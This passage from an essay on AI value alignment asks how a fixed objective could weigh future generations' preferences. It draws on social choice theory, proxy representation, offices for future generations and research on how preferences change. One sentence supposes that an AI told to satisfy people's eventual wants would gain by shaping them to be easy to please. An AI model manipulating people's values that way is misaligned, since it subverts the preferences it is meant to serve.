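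The most serious limit is that Ann can care about Cara's welfare, however strongly, without deferring to Cara's values. Chichilnisky describes the economist Robert Solow's view that sustainable development means not using up humanity's capital, and that replacing one form of capital with another is acceptable. She asks us to imagine replacing every tree on the planet with equally valuable capital. She thinks many people would strongly object, but many economists would not.

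Suppose Ann and Ben are economists of this kind. They expect Use to make their descendants rich, and they judge that Cara and Dev would each be at 7 under Use and at 5 under Keep. Cara and Dev, who would have liked some trees, would each put themselves at 1 under Use and at 8 under Keep. The totals are now 16 + 28*a* for Use and 12 + 20*a* for Keep, so Use's lead grows the more Ann and Ben care. Before women had the vote, many men cared about their wives and daughters, but a man's vote still reflected what he thought was good for them. Ann and Ben could avoid the problem by wanting Cara to have whatever she wants. But if values change between generations and they think hers are mistaken, they may be least willing to do so when it matters most.

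### Counting every generation can still let the first one rule

Even if designers count all generations directly and look for a fair rule to combine their preferences, some generations may have no influence. Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, applied Arrow's conditions to an endless series of generations and found that the first would have to be a dictator.

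Their assumptions, as Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, restate them, are as follows. In each period, one of at least three alternatives happens, and the same alternatives are available in every period. A plan is an endless sequence of these alternatives. Each generation has a complete and consistent ranking of all plans, and the rule must turn these rankings into one complete and consistent social ranking. It must also meet four conditions:

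- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every generation strictly prefers one plan to another, so does the rule.
- How the rule ranks two plans depends only on how the generations rank those two.
- If two plans are the same in the first period, removing that period and moving everything else forward by one doesn't change how the rule ranks them. This is called stationarity.

If a rule meets all four conditions, then whenever the first generation strictly prefers one plan to another, the rule ranks that plan higher, no matter what everyone else prefers.

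Ferejohn and Page left open whether any such rule exists, and Packel proved in 1980 that none does. Bossert and Suzumura blame the way stationarity is set up. When the first period is dropped, the first generation's preferences still count, so every generation judges a period that used to belong to its successor. In their example, everyone prefers one plan to another, but after the shift everyone prefers the opposite, so the rule can't respect both unanimous preferences.

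Their repair is to remove the first generation along with the first period. They also assume that each generation cares only about its own period. Rules that meet the revised conditions do exist, but the first generation still rules, and the proof is short enough to follow. Suppose every generation prefers a high standard of living (H) to a low one (L) in its own period, and consider four plans:

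| | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | H | L | H | L | H | alternating |
| Plan B | L | H | L | H | L | alternating |
| Plan C | H | H | L | H | L | alternating |
| Plan D | L | L | H | L | H | alternating |

A group of generations is decisive if the rule follows the group's preference whenever all its members strictly prefer one option to another. The conditions other than stationarity imply that if we split the generations into two groups, exactly one is decisive. They also imply that the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive. Odd-numbered generations prefer A to B and even-numbered ones prefer B to A. These two groups include every generation, so one of them must be decisive.

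Suppose the odd group is decisive, so the rule ranks A above B. Plan C is an H followed by plan A, and plan A is an H followed by plan B, so by stationarity C ranks above A. Likewise, B is an L followed by A, and D is an L followed by B, so B ranks above D. C therefore ranks above D. But generations 3, 5, 7 and so on all prefer D to C, so they can't be a decisive group. Everyone else (generation 1 and all the even generations) must then be decisive. Only generation 1 is in both this group and the odd group, so it is decisive alone. If the even group is decisive instead, the same steps rank D above C. But every even generation prefers C to D, so this is a contradiction.

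Bossert and Suzumura add the condition that the rule must be indifferent whenever every generation is. Only one rule then remains, which they call the chronological dictatorship. Under it, the first generation decides, the second decides if the first is indifferent, and so on.

A rule that always follows the first generation's preferences amounts to a snapshot taken during that generation's lifetime. The attempt to give everyone standing has again ended in a snapshot, as it did when Wei Dai's AI rewrote itself. In Ferejohn and Page's setting, the first generation could still care about later ones, because generations can have preferences about one another. Bossert and Suzumura's setting doesn't allow such preferences.

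The result covers only rules that use rankings alone, which can't compare how much a policy matters to different generations. The total of 28 to 18 for Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev depends on those comparisons, so neither theorem applies to it.

### Dictatorship of the present, and of the future

Chichilnisky also assumes an endless series of generations, but she allows comparisons between them by giving each a utility between 0 and 1 on a common scale. A plan is then a sequence of numbers, $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3$ and so on, and a criterion *W* scores every such sequence. The score must rise if any one generation becomes better off and the others stay the same.

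She then excludes two kinds of criterion. The first is a dictatorship of the present, under which, whenever one plan beats another, there is some generation after which no change in what happens to people can reverse the result. The second is a dictatorship of the future, under which the ranking of plans doesn't depend on what happens to any finite number of generations.

Ordinary discounting is a dictatorship of the present. Suppose the first generation has a weight of 1/2, and each later generation has half the weight of the one before. A plan called Splurge gives the first ten generations a utility of 1 and everyone afterwards 0, while Steady gives every generation 0.9. Splurge scores 0.999 and Steady scores 0.9. The weights from the fifth generation onwards add up to only 1/16, which is less than Splurge's lead over the first four, so no change to those later generations' lives can reverse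 the ranking. A lower discount rate makes this cutoff later but doesn't remove it. Judging plans by their long-run average has the opposite fault, since it ignores the present.

It might seem that no criterion could avoid both faults, but Chichilnisky shows that adding the two kinds together does:

$$W(\alpha) = \sum_{g=1}^{\infty} \lambda_g \alpha_g + \phi(\alpha)$$

The weights $\lambda_g$ are all positive and have a finite total. The extra term $\phi$ depends only on the very long run, and if the utilities settle towards some level, it can simply be that level. She also proves that every criterion of this kind has this form, provided that it is continuous and that the rate at which it trades one generation's utility against another's doesn't depend on how well off they are. With the same halving weights, Steady now wins:

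| Plan | Discounted part | Long-run part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splurge: 1 for ten generations, then 0 forever | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Steady: 0.9 in every generation | 0.900 | 0.9 | 1.800 |
| Gap: 1 for ten generations, 0 for the next million, then 1 forever | 0.999 | 1 | 1.999 |

We can apply her test to a snapshot in which living people care about later generations. If each person's weights for those generations have a finite total, so do everyone's weights combined. The snapshot is then a discounted sum, which fails the test as a dictatorship of the present even though it gives every future generation some weight. But if just one living person also cares about the long run for its own sake, and the designers give that person any weight, the objective gains a term like $\phi$ and passes the test.

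The test is easy to pass. For example, the plan called Gap ranks above Steady even though it leaves a million generations in a row with nothing. The long-run term depends only on the level at which things eventually settle, so it doesn't protect any particular generation.

If the world ends, the long-run term $\phi$ protects nobody, because it is zero for any plan in which only finitely many generations have positive utility. Chichilnisky accepts that life on earth will end and replies with a result about renewable resources. If we weigh a finite number of generations equally and increase that number, the best plan spends a growing share of its time near the highest utility that the resource can sustain forever. The best plan under her criterion, where one exists, approaches the same level. So the long-run term can stand in for a future that is long but finite.

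This works for a forest, which grows back if people don't cut too much of it early on. It doesn't work for a resource that only runs down, because the highest level of consumption people can sustain forever is zero. In that case, Chichilnisky notes, her criterion recommends the same plan as discounting, unless people value having some of the stock left as well as using it. Whether it would favour Keep therefore depends on what Ann and Ben's resource is. In any case, Cara and Dev belong to the generation right after Ann and Ben's, so the long-run term gives them no weight. Their only weight is $\lambda_2$, which must be positive but can be as small as we like.

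## Can proxies represent people who do not yet exist?

Designers who don't want Cara and Dev to depend on the goodwill of Ann and Ben could use a proxy, which is a person, body or model that states preferences on behalf of people who can't state their own. Baum counts learning the values of future generations as a measurement problem, and proxies are an attempt to measure those values before the people who will hold them exist.

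On the fixing date, the proxy writes down how each later person would score every possible future. The designers then add those scores to the ones they collected from the living:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i \in N_t} w_i \, u_{i,t}(x) + w \sum_{j \in F} \hat{u}_j(x)$$

Here $F$ is the list of later people the proxy represents, $\hat{u}_j(x)$ is the proxy's estimate of how person $j$ would score the future $x$, and $w$ is the weight each person gets. Somebody has to choose $w$ and make the estimates.

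### How much should the proxy's scores weigh?

Suppose the proxy correctly reports that Cara and Dev would each score Use at 1 and Keep at 8. The totals are 16 + 2*w* for Use and 12 + 16*w* for Keep. Keep wins once *w* exceeds 2/7, so Cara and Dev can reverse the result even if each counts for less than a third as much as Ann.

If the proxy speaks for a thousand people like Cara, the threshold falls to about 0.0006. At equal weights, these thousand people's scores favour Keep by 7,000 points. Even if Ann and Ben both scored Use at 10 and Keep at 0, they would favour Use by only 20. Whoever sets the proxy's scores therefore decides the outcome. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, notes the same difficulty for democracies. Future people outnumber present ones, so a rule of one voice, one vote might give the future too much priority.

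Designers could instead give later people a fixed block of weight to share. With Ann and Ben at a weight of 1 each, Keep wins once the block exceeds 4/7, or 22 percent of the total weight, however many people share it. A block of 5 percent of the total weight would add only about 0.7 points to Keep's side, enough only to break a near-tie. If a thousand later people instead had the same individual weight as Ann and Ben, they would hold 99.8 percent of the total. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer any of these shares, and a fixed block has the drawback that each later person counts for less the more of them there are.

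As with Ann and Ben, the result also depends on the scale of the scores. If the proxy reports 4 and 32 instead of 1 and 8, the threshold for *w* drops from 2/7 to 1/14, so a zealous proxy could cancel out a low weight by reporting larger scores. Requiring every proxy to use a scale from 0 to 10 would limit this, but a proxy who answered 0 and 10 would still lower the threshold to 1/5.

Proxies may also count Cara and Dev twice. If Ann and Ben each already add a fraction *a* of Cara's and Dev's scores to their own, the totals become

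$$\text{Use: } 16 + 4a + 2w$$

$$\text{Keep: } 12 + 32a + 16w$$

and Keep wins when 14*w* + 28*a* is greater than 4. Suppose both fractions are 1/10. Ann's and Ben's concern would be too weak to change the result alone (it would have to exceed 1/7), and so would the proxy's weight. Together they come to 4.2, and Keep wins.

Each later person's real weight in this sum is *w* + 2*a*, where *w* is the proxy's weight and *a* is how much Ann and Ben each care about that person relative to themselves. If *a* is one half and the designers want Cara to count exactly as much as Ann counts for herself, the proxy's weight should be zero. In a large population, even slight concern adds up. If eight billion people each cared about Cara a billionth as much as about themselves, her weight would be 8 even without a proxy.

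This double counting may not be a mistake, since living people with friends also count more than once. But the designers have to treat everyone alike. They could remove concern for others from every living person's score and have proxies represent the unborn, or they could keep that concern and subtract it from the proxy's weight. To subtract it, they would need to know *a*, which is hard to measure, and Ann might report less concern if she hears that someone else is looking after Cara.

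### Needs, predicted values and better judgment

So far we have assumed the proxy knows that Cara would say 1 and 8. A proxy might offer those numbers as a summary of Cara's basic interests, a prediction of her values, or a claim about what she would choose under better conditions, and each of these needs different evidence.

The best evidence about future people concerns their basic interests. Zwarthoed reports the argument, made by Kavka and Warren and later by Ekeli, that people in circumstances very unlike ours will still need fresh air, clean water and nutritious food. A proxy would need to know some human physiology and enough environmental science to work out what each policy does to the air and water, but it wouldn't have to know who will be born. This matters because of a puzzle that Zwarthoed takes from the non-identity problem. If depleting and conserving resources bring different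 people into existence, then representatives who vote for either policy can claim to speak for the people who result. A proxy for human needs can at least say which policy will leave more of those needs unmet.

But needs set minimum standards and give little guidance above them. If both policies leave plenty of clean water, this kind of proxy has no grounds for ranking Keep above Use. Cara's wish to live among trees doesn't count, just as it didn't when Ann and Ben thought like economists and considered the trees replaceable.

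A proxy who predicts Cara's values could include the trees. Zwarthoed thinks such predictions are possible to some extent for nearer generations, because our values shape theirs through education and institutions that outlive us. To trust such a prediction, we would want data on how values have moved between past generations and a record of earlier forecasts that came true. Neither would help much for people born centuries from now.

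But the AI will shape their values too. Suppose people who grow up under Use never see the resource intact, don't miss it, and score Use at 8 and Keep at 3. People who grow up under Keep value what they have, and score Use at 1 and Keep at 8.

| | Use | Keep | The AI follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 16 | 12 | |
| With two people predicted to grow up under Use | 32 | 18 | Use |
| With two people predicted to grow up under Keep | 18 | 28 | Keep |

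A proxy who expects the AI to follow Use will report 8 and 3, the AI will follow Use, and the prediction will come true. A proxy who expects Keep will be equally accurate. Since each prediction brings about the policy that makes it correct, the designers can't use accuracy to choose which one to record. Zwarthoed thinks we can predict the next generation's values because we help to form them, but that influence is also why the prediction can't settle what we should do. The designers could record "whatever Cara turns out to want" and let the AI fill in the numbers later, but then the AI would gain by making her easy to please.

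A proxy might try to avoid this problem by stating Cara's idealized preferences. These are hard to establish even for living people, but the designers can at least give Ann some of the information she lacks and see whether she changes her mind. For Cara, they need a set of preferences to start from, and using her predicted values would be circular. The starting point wouldn't matter if everyone reached the same preferences after enough reflection, but then Ann's idealized preferences would do just as well, and Cara wouldn't need a proxy.

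### Speaking for people who cannot choose or dismiss you

Könczöl (2013), in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy*, argues that future persons have no actual rights or interests, and considers this a serious obstacle to representing them now. He would base institutions instead on the psychological fact that people today care about future generations. Joel Feinberg took the opposite view. He held that anyone who has interests can be represented, and that future people will have interests because they will be human, even if we don't know who they will be.

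On Könczöl's view, a proxy is a device for bringing out Ann's concern for Cara, so adding the proxy's scores to Ann's would mistakenly count that concern twice. Feinberg's view leaves room for a separate term in the sum. It seems the better starting point here, since Cara will have preferences about the world she finds whether or not Ann ever thought about her.

Even so, Cara can't choose her representative, tell them what she wants, or keep an eye on what they do. Zwarthoed lists these as the parts of an ordinary relationship between a constituent and a representative. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, concludes that the representation of future generations will probably stay inadequate because it lacks the accountability that exists between people alive at the same time.

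The usual reply is that someone who speaks for the unborn has to be what political theorists call a trustee, who uses their own judgment about their constituents' interests, rather than a delegate, who follows their constituents' stated wishes. On accountability, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge contrasts controlling representatives through the threat of dismissal with choosing them carefully in the first place. We hire judges and nannies mostly in the second way, by looking for competence, honesty and a real wish to do the job well. Under Anja Karnein's model of surrogate representation, which draws on Mansbridge, candidates must show by their personal characteristics or the positions they defend that they are suited to represent the group. Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, propose a test of "hypothetical acceptance", which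 a candidate passes if future people would accept them as their representative.

Careful selection makes a lot depend on a single decision, because we can't dismiss a proxy once the objective is fixed, as we could a nanny. Cara also never gets a vote of her own later, so Setälä's worry applies more strongly to a snapshot objective than to the parliaments she writes about.

Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 to reserve an unspecified number of seats in parliament for representatives of future people. The candidates and voters for those seats would come from groups that campaign for environmental sustainability, and these voters might give up their ordinary vote so that nobody had two. Kristian Skagen Ekeli objected that environmentalists are too alike to speak for future people, whose interests ought to remain open to debate. Dobson's voters would certainly be motivated, but they would record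 only one view of the future.

Ekeli's 2005 proposal would give every citizen a second vote for representatives of future people, who would hold about 5 percent of the seats. A qualified majority of these representatives could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. Ordinary parties and business lobbies couldn't run for these seats, and courts would enforce the ban, which would give judges a good deal of power over who may speak for future people. Citizens might also vote for whichever future-oriented party asks the least of them. Ekeli hopes that a second ballot would at least make people think about the future as a separate question.

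In a later proposal, Ekeli dropped the special representatives and let any third of the legislature demand a delay or a referendum. The weighted sum has no equivalent of these powers. Ekeli wanted delays because they give people time to change their minds, whereas a 5 percent weight in a snapshot would be small and never change.

Dennis Thompson would choose proxies at random from among citizens, because ordinary people today probably resemble ordinary people in the future more than the members of an expert commission do. But randomly chosen citizens may not care more about the future than anyone else. Zwarthoed mentions a 2002 citizens' jury in Maryland in which five of the eighteen members opposed the United States' joining the Kyoto protocol on climate change. Thompson, in *Representing future generations*, also suggests that living people act as trustees of the democratic process itself.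 Ann would then hold Cara's ability to decide in trust, and wouldn't need to guess what Cara will want. A one-time record of scores can't preserve that ability unless it leaves the decision open.

All these proposals face an objection from Karsten Klint Jensen. The future needs representatives only if living people don't care enough about it, but in that case we can't trust living people to select those representatives or to serve in that role. Jensen named the objection after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

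The objection is weaker than it looks, because living people differ in how much concern they have, and that concern can change. In the example, Ben already favours Keep and would gladly accept a proxy, and Ann might agree to one before she knew how it would affect the choice between Use and Keep. Zwarthoed replies that representation can change people's attitudes, by making them see a policy differently or by giving those who already care an occasion to say so. Researchers in Japan have tested something close to this claim.

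### Experiments with imaginary future generations

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed in 2015 that some living people play the part of an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with the rest. He and his colleagues tried this with students at Kochi University of Technology in *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya et al., 2016).

Groups of three students chose between two options. For the first group in a chain, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700 yen, to be divided among the members. If a group chose A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group, while B left them unchanged. Five groups decided in turn, and a sixth received whatever the fifth left it. Each group could see the earlier decisions on a whiteboard, and earned nothing if it didn't agree within ten minutes. The students didn't know how many groups there would be.

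The 180 students who made decisions were divided into groups across twelve chains. In seven of the chains, one member of each group drew a card with an instruction to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This proxy earned nothing extra for the role, since the proxy's pay still depended on the group's own choice. Groups with a proxy chose the sustainable option B in 21 of 35 cases (60 percent), compared with 7 of 25 cases (28 percent) in the five chains without proxies.

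The proxies also influenced the other members. Of those whose final opinion the researchers could classify, 54 percent favoured B, compared with 28 percent of the students in groups without a proxy. However, 10 of the 33 proxies ended up favouring A, even though it was worse for the people they represented.

Kamijo and colleagues then used a questionnaire to measure how prosocial the students were, meaning how strongly they preferred outcomes that were good and equal for everyone. In groups where all three members were prosocial, the proxy made no significant difference. Among groups with at least one member who wasn't, 13 of the 21 with a proxy chose B, and none of the 9 without one did. This is evidence against Jensen's dilemma, because the proxies seem to have mattered most where members had less concern for others. However, the students filled in the questionnaire after their discussion,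 which may have affected their answers.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The main statistical test treats the 60 decisions as independent, although later groups knew what earlier ones had done. The number of groups choosing B in each chain ranged from zero to three out of five without proxies and from two to five with them, so the ranges overlap. Among the fifth groups in each chain, B won less often with a proxy (2 of 7) than without one (3 of 5), though numbers this small may be chance. Kamijo and colleagues point out that Japanese students instructed by professors may have done what they thought the professors wanted, and that one proxy in a group of three is a large share. Choosing B also cost each member only about 300 yen.

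For a snapshot objective, the bigger limitation is that everybody in the laboratory knew the later groups wanted more yen. The experiment therefore tests whether a proxy can get other people to take a known interest seriously, not whether a proxy can work out what Cara values. The proxies also had their effect by talking to people. If designers arranged for a proxy to talk with Ann and Ben before the fixing date, the discussion would change the scores Ann and Ben give, raising *a* rather than *w*. Designers who then added the proxy's own scores would be counting Cara and Dev twice.

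### What happened to offices for future generations

Governments have given such proxies real power. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had a Commission for Future Generations from 2001. According to Zwarthoed, its head, the judge Shlomo Shoham, could comment on any bill he thought particularly relevant to future generations and had a right to enough time to prepare his comments. That let him delay legislation, including the state budget, and a blocked budget would have forced new elections. He used this leverage to make the government enact a law on integrating children with special needs into schools, though the first children to benefit were already alive. Nobody replaced him in 2006, and in 2010 the Knesset dissolved the commission, arguing that it cost too much and had too much power to interfere with members' work.

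Hungary created an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2007, after a campaign by an environmental organisation, and Sándor Fülöp took up the post in 2008. A new constitution abolished the separate office in 2012 and made its successor a deputy to a general ombudsman for fundamental rights. According to Zwarthoed, writing in 2018, the deputy could still propose laws and join investigations, and dealt with more than 400 complaints in 2013. But the deputy could no longer decide independently which cases to take up, and had to speak through the general ombudsman.

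The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has lasted longer with less power. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires the commissioner to report on how public bodies should better safeguard future generations' ability to meet their needs. This wording makes the office a proxy for basic interests rather than for predicted values. The commissioner can also review how well a public body is doing this, and has reviewed the Welsh Government itself, but the government doesn't have to agree. Cwmbran Life reports that Mick Antoniw, a former minister, told a committee of the Welsh parliament that the Act should have given the commissioner "proper teeth".

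That committee published its findings on the Act's first ten years as *Fit for the Future?* (2026). The current commissioner, Derek Walker, welcomed them and proposed new mechanisms for long-term governance in *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026). In October 2026 he asked ministers not to revive a rejected motorway scheme around Newport (Emily Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). He also called for a pause in approving AI data centres until there is national guidance. The call came with a poll, necessarily of living people, in which 66 percent of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' effect on natural resources (Stephen Price, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). Within weeks, ministers announced that they were discussing another data centre with a private investor (Shipton, *Countryside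 charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

The United Nations has moved more slowly. In 1992 Malta proposed a guardian who would speak for future generations but have no power to make decisions, and the proposal failed. A plan for a high-level representative failed in 2012, when opponents said it would threaten national sovereignty, add bureaucracy and favour the future too much. The question returned at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. Farsight's *How the UN Plans to Govern for Generations to Come* credits the summit with bringing it towards the centre of discussions about global governance. The result is less clear, because accounts of the Welsh office's tenth anniversary in 2026 differ. Stephen Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* says the UN has "proposed" a special envoy for future generations, while Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years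 of Future Generations Commissioner Role* says it has "created" one.

Smith, in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, draws on Israel, Hungary and Wales to identify three threats to the legitimacy of offices that represent future people: they are unelected but constrain elected governments, each must speak for many conflicting future interests, and politicians can easily abolish them. He recommends involving the public more. Beckman and Uggla, whom Zwarthoed cites, argue that ombudsmen are more legitimate because they have no power to compel, and that this hasn't made them ineffective. The Israeli and Hungarian cases fit the suspicion that strong offices provoke the politicians who can abolish them, but three countries are too few to establish a rule.

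Putting a weight for Cara into a snapshot objective would solve the problem of fragility, because no parliament could later remove it. But the designers would also know that the weight was permanent, and they would have at least as much reason as the Knesset to keep it small. If they set it too high or too low, nobody could reverse the decision as the Knesset did in 2010.

### Could a language model speak for them?

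A language model could serve as a proxy and easily produce scores for a million imagined descendants in different circumstances, which might answer Smith's complaint that one office can't represent them all. It would also make the choice of weight more pressing, because if each imagined descendant counted equally, anyone could increase the group's weight by adding more.

Recent research on models as representatives concerns people who already exist. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) defines representation as making an absent individual's preferences present through a proxy. Its case study suggests that developers can fine-tune models to represent particular people in a search for consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a publicly available platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users, and notes that any representation leaves a gap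 in legitimacy because decisions are made for people rather than by them. But users of such a platform are absent only from the discussion, and can read what their agents said and object.

The usual way to test such models also requires people who can be surveyed. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that researchers mostly compare a model's answers with people's survey answers, which treats the model as a delegate. The paper argues for also considering models that act as trustees. A model that spoke for Cara would have to be a trustee, and there would be no survey to compare its answers with.

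*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) finds that language models produce discussions that look proper but often don't reason about an issue as people do. In a pilot study, giving the models different personas didn't reproduce the way human groups deliberate. If that holds more generally, a million simulated descendants might disagree far less than a million real ones, and their agreement would be evidence about the model rather than about future people. A model trained on what people have written so far may also tend to give Cara today's opinions and present them as those of future people.

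Researchers could still test one part of a proxy's job, which is predicting what later people will want. For example, they could train a model only on texts written before 1960, have it predict what people in 2020 would want, and compare its predictions with surveys from 2020. They would need to repeat the test for many dates and countries. If the model did well, there would be some reason to trust its forecasts of people's values over a few decades. Predictions about people born from now on are harder to use, because the designers would learn how accurate they were only after the AI's objective had been fixed.

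No comparable test exists for what future people would want under better conditions, since no survey records it. The evidence about their basic interests comes from medicine and environmental science, and a model can summarize that evidence but adds no authority to it. Even the test on old texts covers only the history that took place. The designers need to know what people would value if they grew up under Use and if they grew up under Keep, but at most one of those groups will ever exist.

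## How much do preferences change, and what changes them?

Recording Ann's scores once does her little harm if they would hardly change in the next fifty years, but if they change from week to week, the record depends on which day the designers asked her. Researchers have measured how preferences change over days, over years of adult life and between generations, mostly with surveys on moral and political questions.

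### The same question a few days later

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants read eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. They took part in up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average, and judged 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

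When shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, these people gave a different answer from their usual one between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and less so when some facts favoured each.

People can change their answers without changing their preferences. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes weren't just random noise, because they were more common on pairs that a person found difficult, among people who weighed more of the facts, and (slightly) among people who took longer to decide. But noise would also cause more changes on difficult pairs. In the statistical model they use to estimate difficulty, each patient gets a score, and the larger the gap between the scores, the more reliably a person picks the higher-scoring patient. When the gap is 2.75, a person picks the lower-scoring patient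 6 percent of the time, and when it is 1.4, they do so 20 percent of the time. So the whole range of 6 to 20 percent could come from people with fixed preferences who sometimes make mistakes.

A better test is whether a person's choices differ more as time passes, since a constant rate of slips wouldn't cause that. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs. Agreement between the models fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

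They also sorted the participants by whether their answers to the repeated pairs were steady and whether their models were. The 196 people with steady answers relied increasingly on a few facts. They may have been getting tired and cutting corners, or working out what they really thought. Designers would probably want to ignore the effects of tiredness and record the considered view, but a list of choices looks the same in both cases. Another 153 people were unsteady on both counts and kept shifting the weight they gave to different facts. Their preferences may not have been fully formed yet, or they may have been answering carelessly.

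Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Those reasons can be inaccurate too, since even the participants with the steadiest answers claimed to weigh more facts than their choices reflected. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference while answering a question rather than recalling one they already had. Participants may therefore have had no preference about some of the kidney decisions before they were asked.

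The researchers also trained AI models to predict the choices, and compared the error rates for people who were unsteady on both counts and people who were steady on both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group when each model learned from one person's choices, and 5 points higher when a single language model learned from everyone's. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because no model can predict a slip. But in three of the four sessions tested, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as people made more choices after the training session, as we would expect if their preferences were changing.

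Slips hardly matter to an objective that adds up the scores of a large population, because they mostly cancel out. If each of a million people's scores is off by about 3 points in a random direction, the total is typically off by about 3,000, or 0.003 points per person. But slips could easily reverse a choice that depends only on Ann and Ben, whose totals are 4 points apart. A large snapshot goes wrong when changes last and move many people in the same direction. The kidney study was too short to show much of this kind of change.

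### Over an adult life

If designers asked Ann how much she expects to change, her answer might be wrong. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 adults about their personalities, values and preferences. People of all ages said they had changed a lot over the past ten years but expected to change relatively little over the next ten. They may underestimate how much they will change, or they may exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case their forecasts could be about right.

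Panel surveys don't rely on memory, because they interview the same people repeatedly and compare their answers. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used three rounds of interviews, two years apart, from the General Social Survey of American adults to test two models of how adults arrive at their answers. In the active updating model, people adjust their last answer in response to what has happened since, so changes tend to last. In the settled dispositions model, people acquire a fixed tendency early in life, and any departure from it is temporary.

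The third interview helps distinguish these accounts. If people update, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, whereas if their dispositions are settled, both should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 questions, and for most of the others, the second answer predicted the third only slightly better than the first did.

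One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those repeated the new answer in the third. If every change had been a slip or a passing mood, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have repeated it. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

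That figure is about half what it should be. People who have really changed their minds would all give the new answer again, and only the rest would split evenly. The result of 147 therefore implies 37 real changes, plus 110 people from an even split of the remaining 220. Those 37 people are still only 1.6 percent of the sample.

Small changes can add up over a lifetime. If 1.6 percent of people, chosen at random, changed their minds for good every two years, about 8 percent would have done so at least once after ten years and 28 percent after forty. A snapshot would then describe most people's views on this question fairly well for decades, though after forty years it would be wrong about more than a quarter of people. The overall split of opinion would shift less if some people moved in each direction, because their changes would partly cancel out.

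Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change on some subjects, including all six questions about gay rights, a prominent issue in American politics at the time. Habits and commitments that other people or institutions help maintain, such as going to church or belonging to a political party, also changed more durably than private opinions. On a few subjects, including political views and whether most people can be trusted, adults aged 30 or under made lasting changes to their answers, while older adults showed no sign of doing so. An AI's objective may therefore be fixed before young people's views have settled.

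Some of this is not a change of preference in the sense that matters for a snapshot. The strongest evidence of updating came from a question about confidence in the leadership of the executive branch of the federal government, and the president changed between the 2008 and 2010 interviews. Someone whose confidence rose or fell may have wanted the same things from a government all along. A snapshot objective can handle such a case, because it records how Ann ranks whole futures, including futures with different presidents.

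Other researchers think short panels miss too much. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels. It contrasts the claim that lasting change is rare after the formative years with growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major life transitions, and proposes a model in which early experience has a lasting effect but people can still adapt. The disagreement may be partly about how much change is enough to count. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measures change on 609 survey items in five countries and finds that change within individuals is common but generally small. A person's views may shift a little over twenty years and still be much closer to their old views than to someone else's.

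Kiley and Vaisey's method also can't detect updating when everyone's answers move by the same amount in the same direction, because their model absorbs the shift into its baseline. This is the kind of shift that matters most for a snapshot that adds up everyone's scores, so we also need to look at how whole populations change over decades.

### Change that arrives with new people

In 1972, over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. An AI whose objective was fixed to people's preferences in 1972 would still give that view the weight it had then.

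Public opinion can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger ones with different views take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same period. In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout (2022) studied 283 variables in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2018. Differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them for 195 of the variables, or 69 percent. The most recent cohorts were more liberal than the oldest on 62 percent of opinion questions and more conservative on 5 percent.

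People within each cohort had also changed their minds as adults, becoming more liberal on 51 percent of the opinion questions and more conservative on 11 percent.

The typical change is large enough to turn a minority into a majority on a closely divided question. For the median variable, year of birth and year of interview together have a correlation of 0.18 with people's answers and account for only about 3 percent of the variation between people. Two groups of equal size would produce the same correlation if 41 percent of one and 59 percent of the other agreed with a statement.

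Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, drew a stronger conclusion from 178 variables in the same survey, inferring that cohort replacement is by far the strongest driver of change and that ageing seldom affects attitudes. His method can't separately estimate the effects of ageing, cohort and the events of a particular year. No method can without extra assumptions, because a person's birth year and the survey year determine their age.

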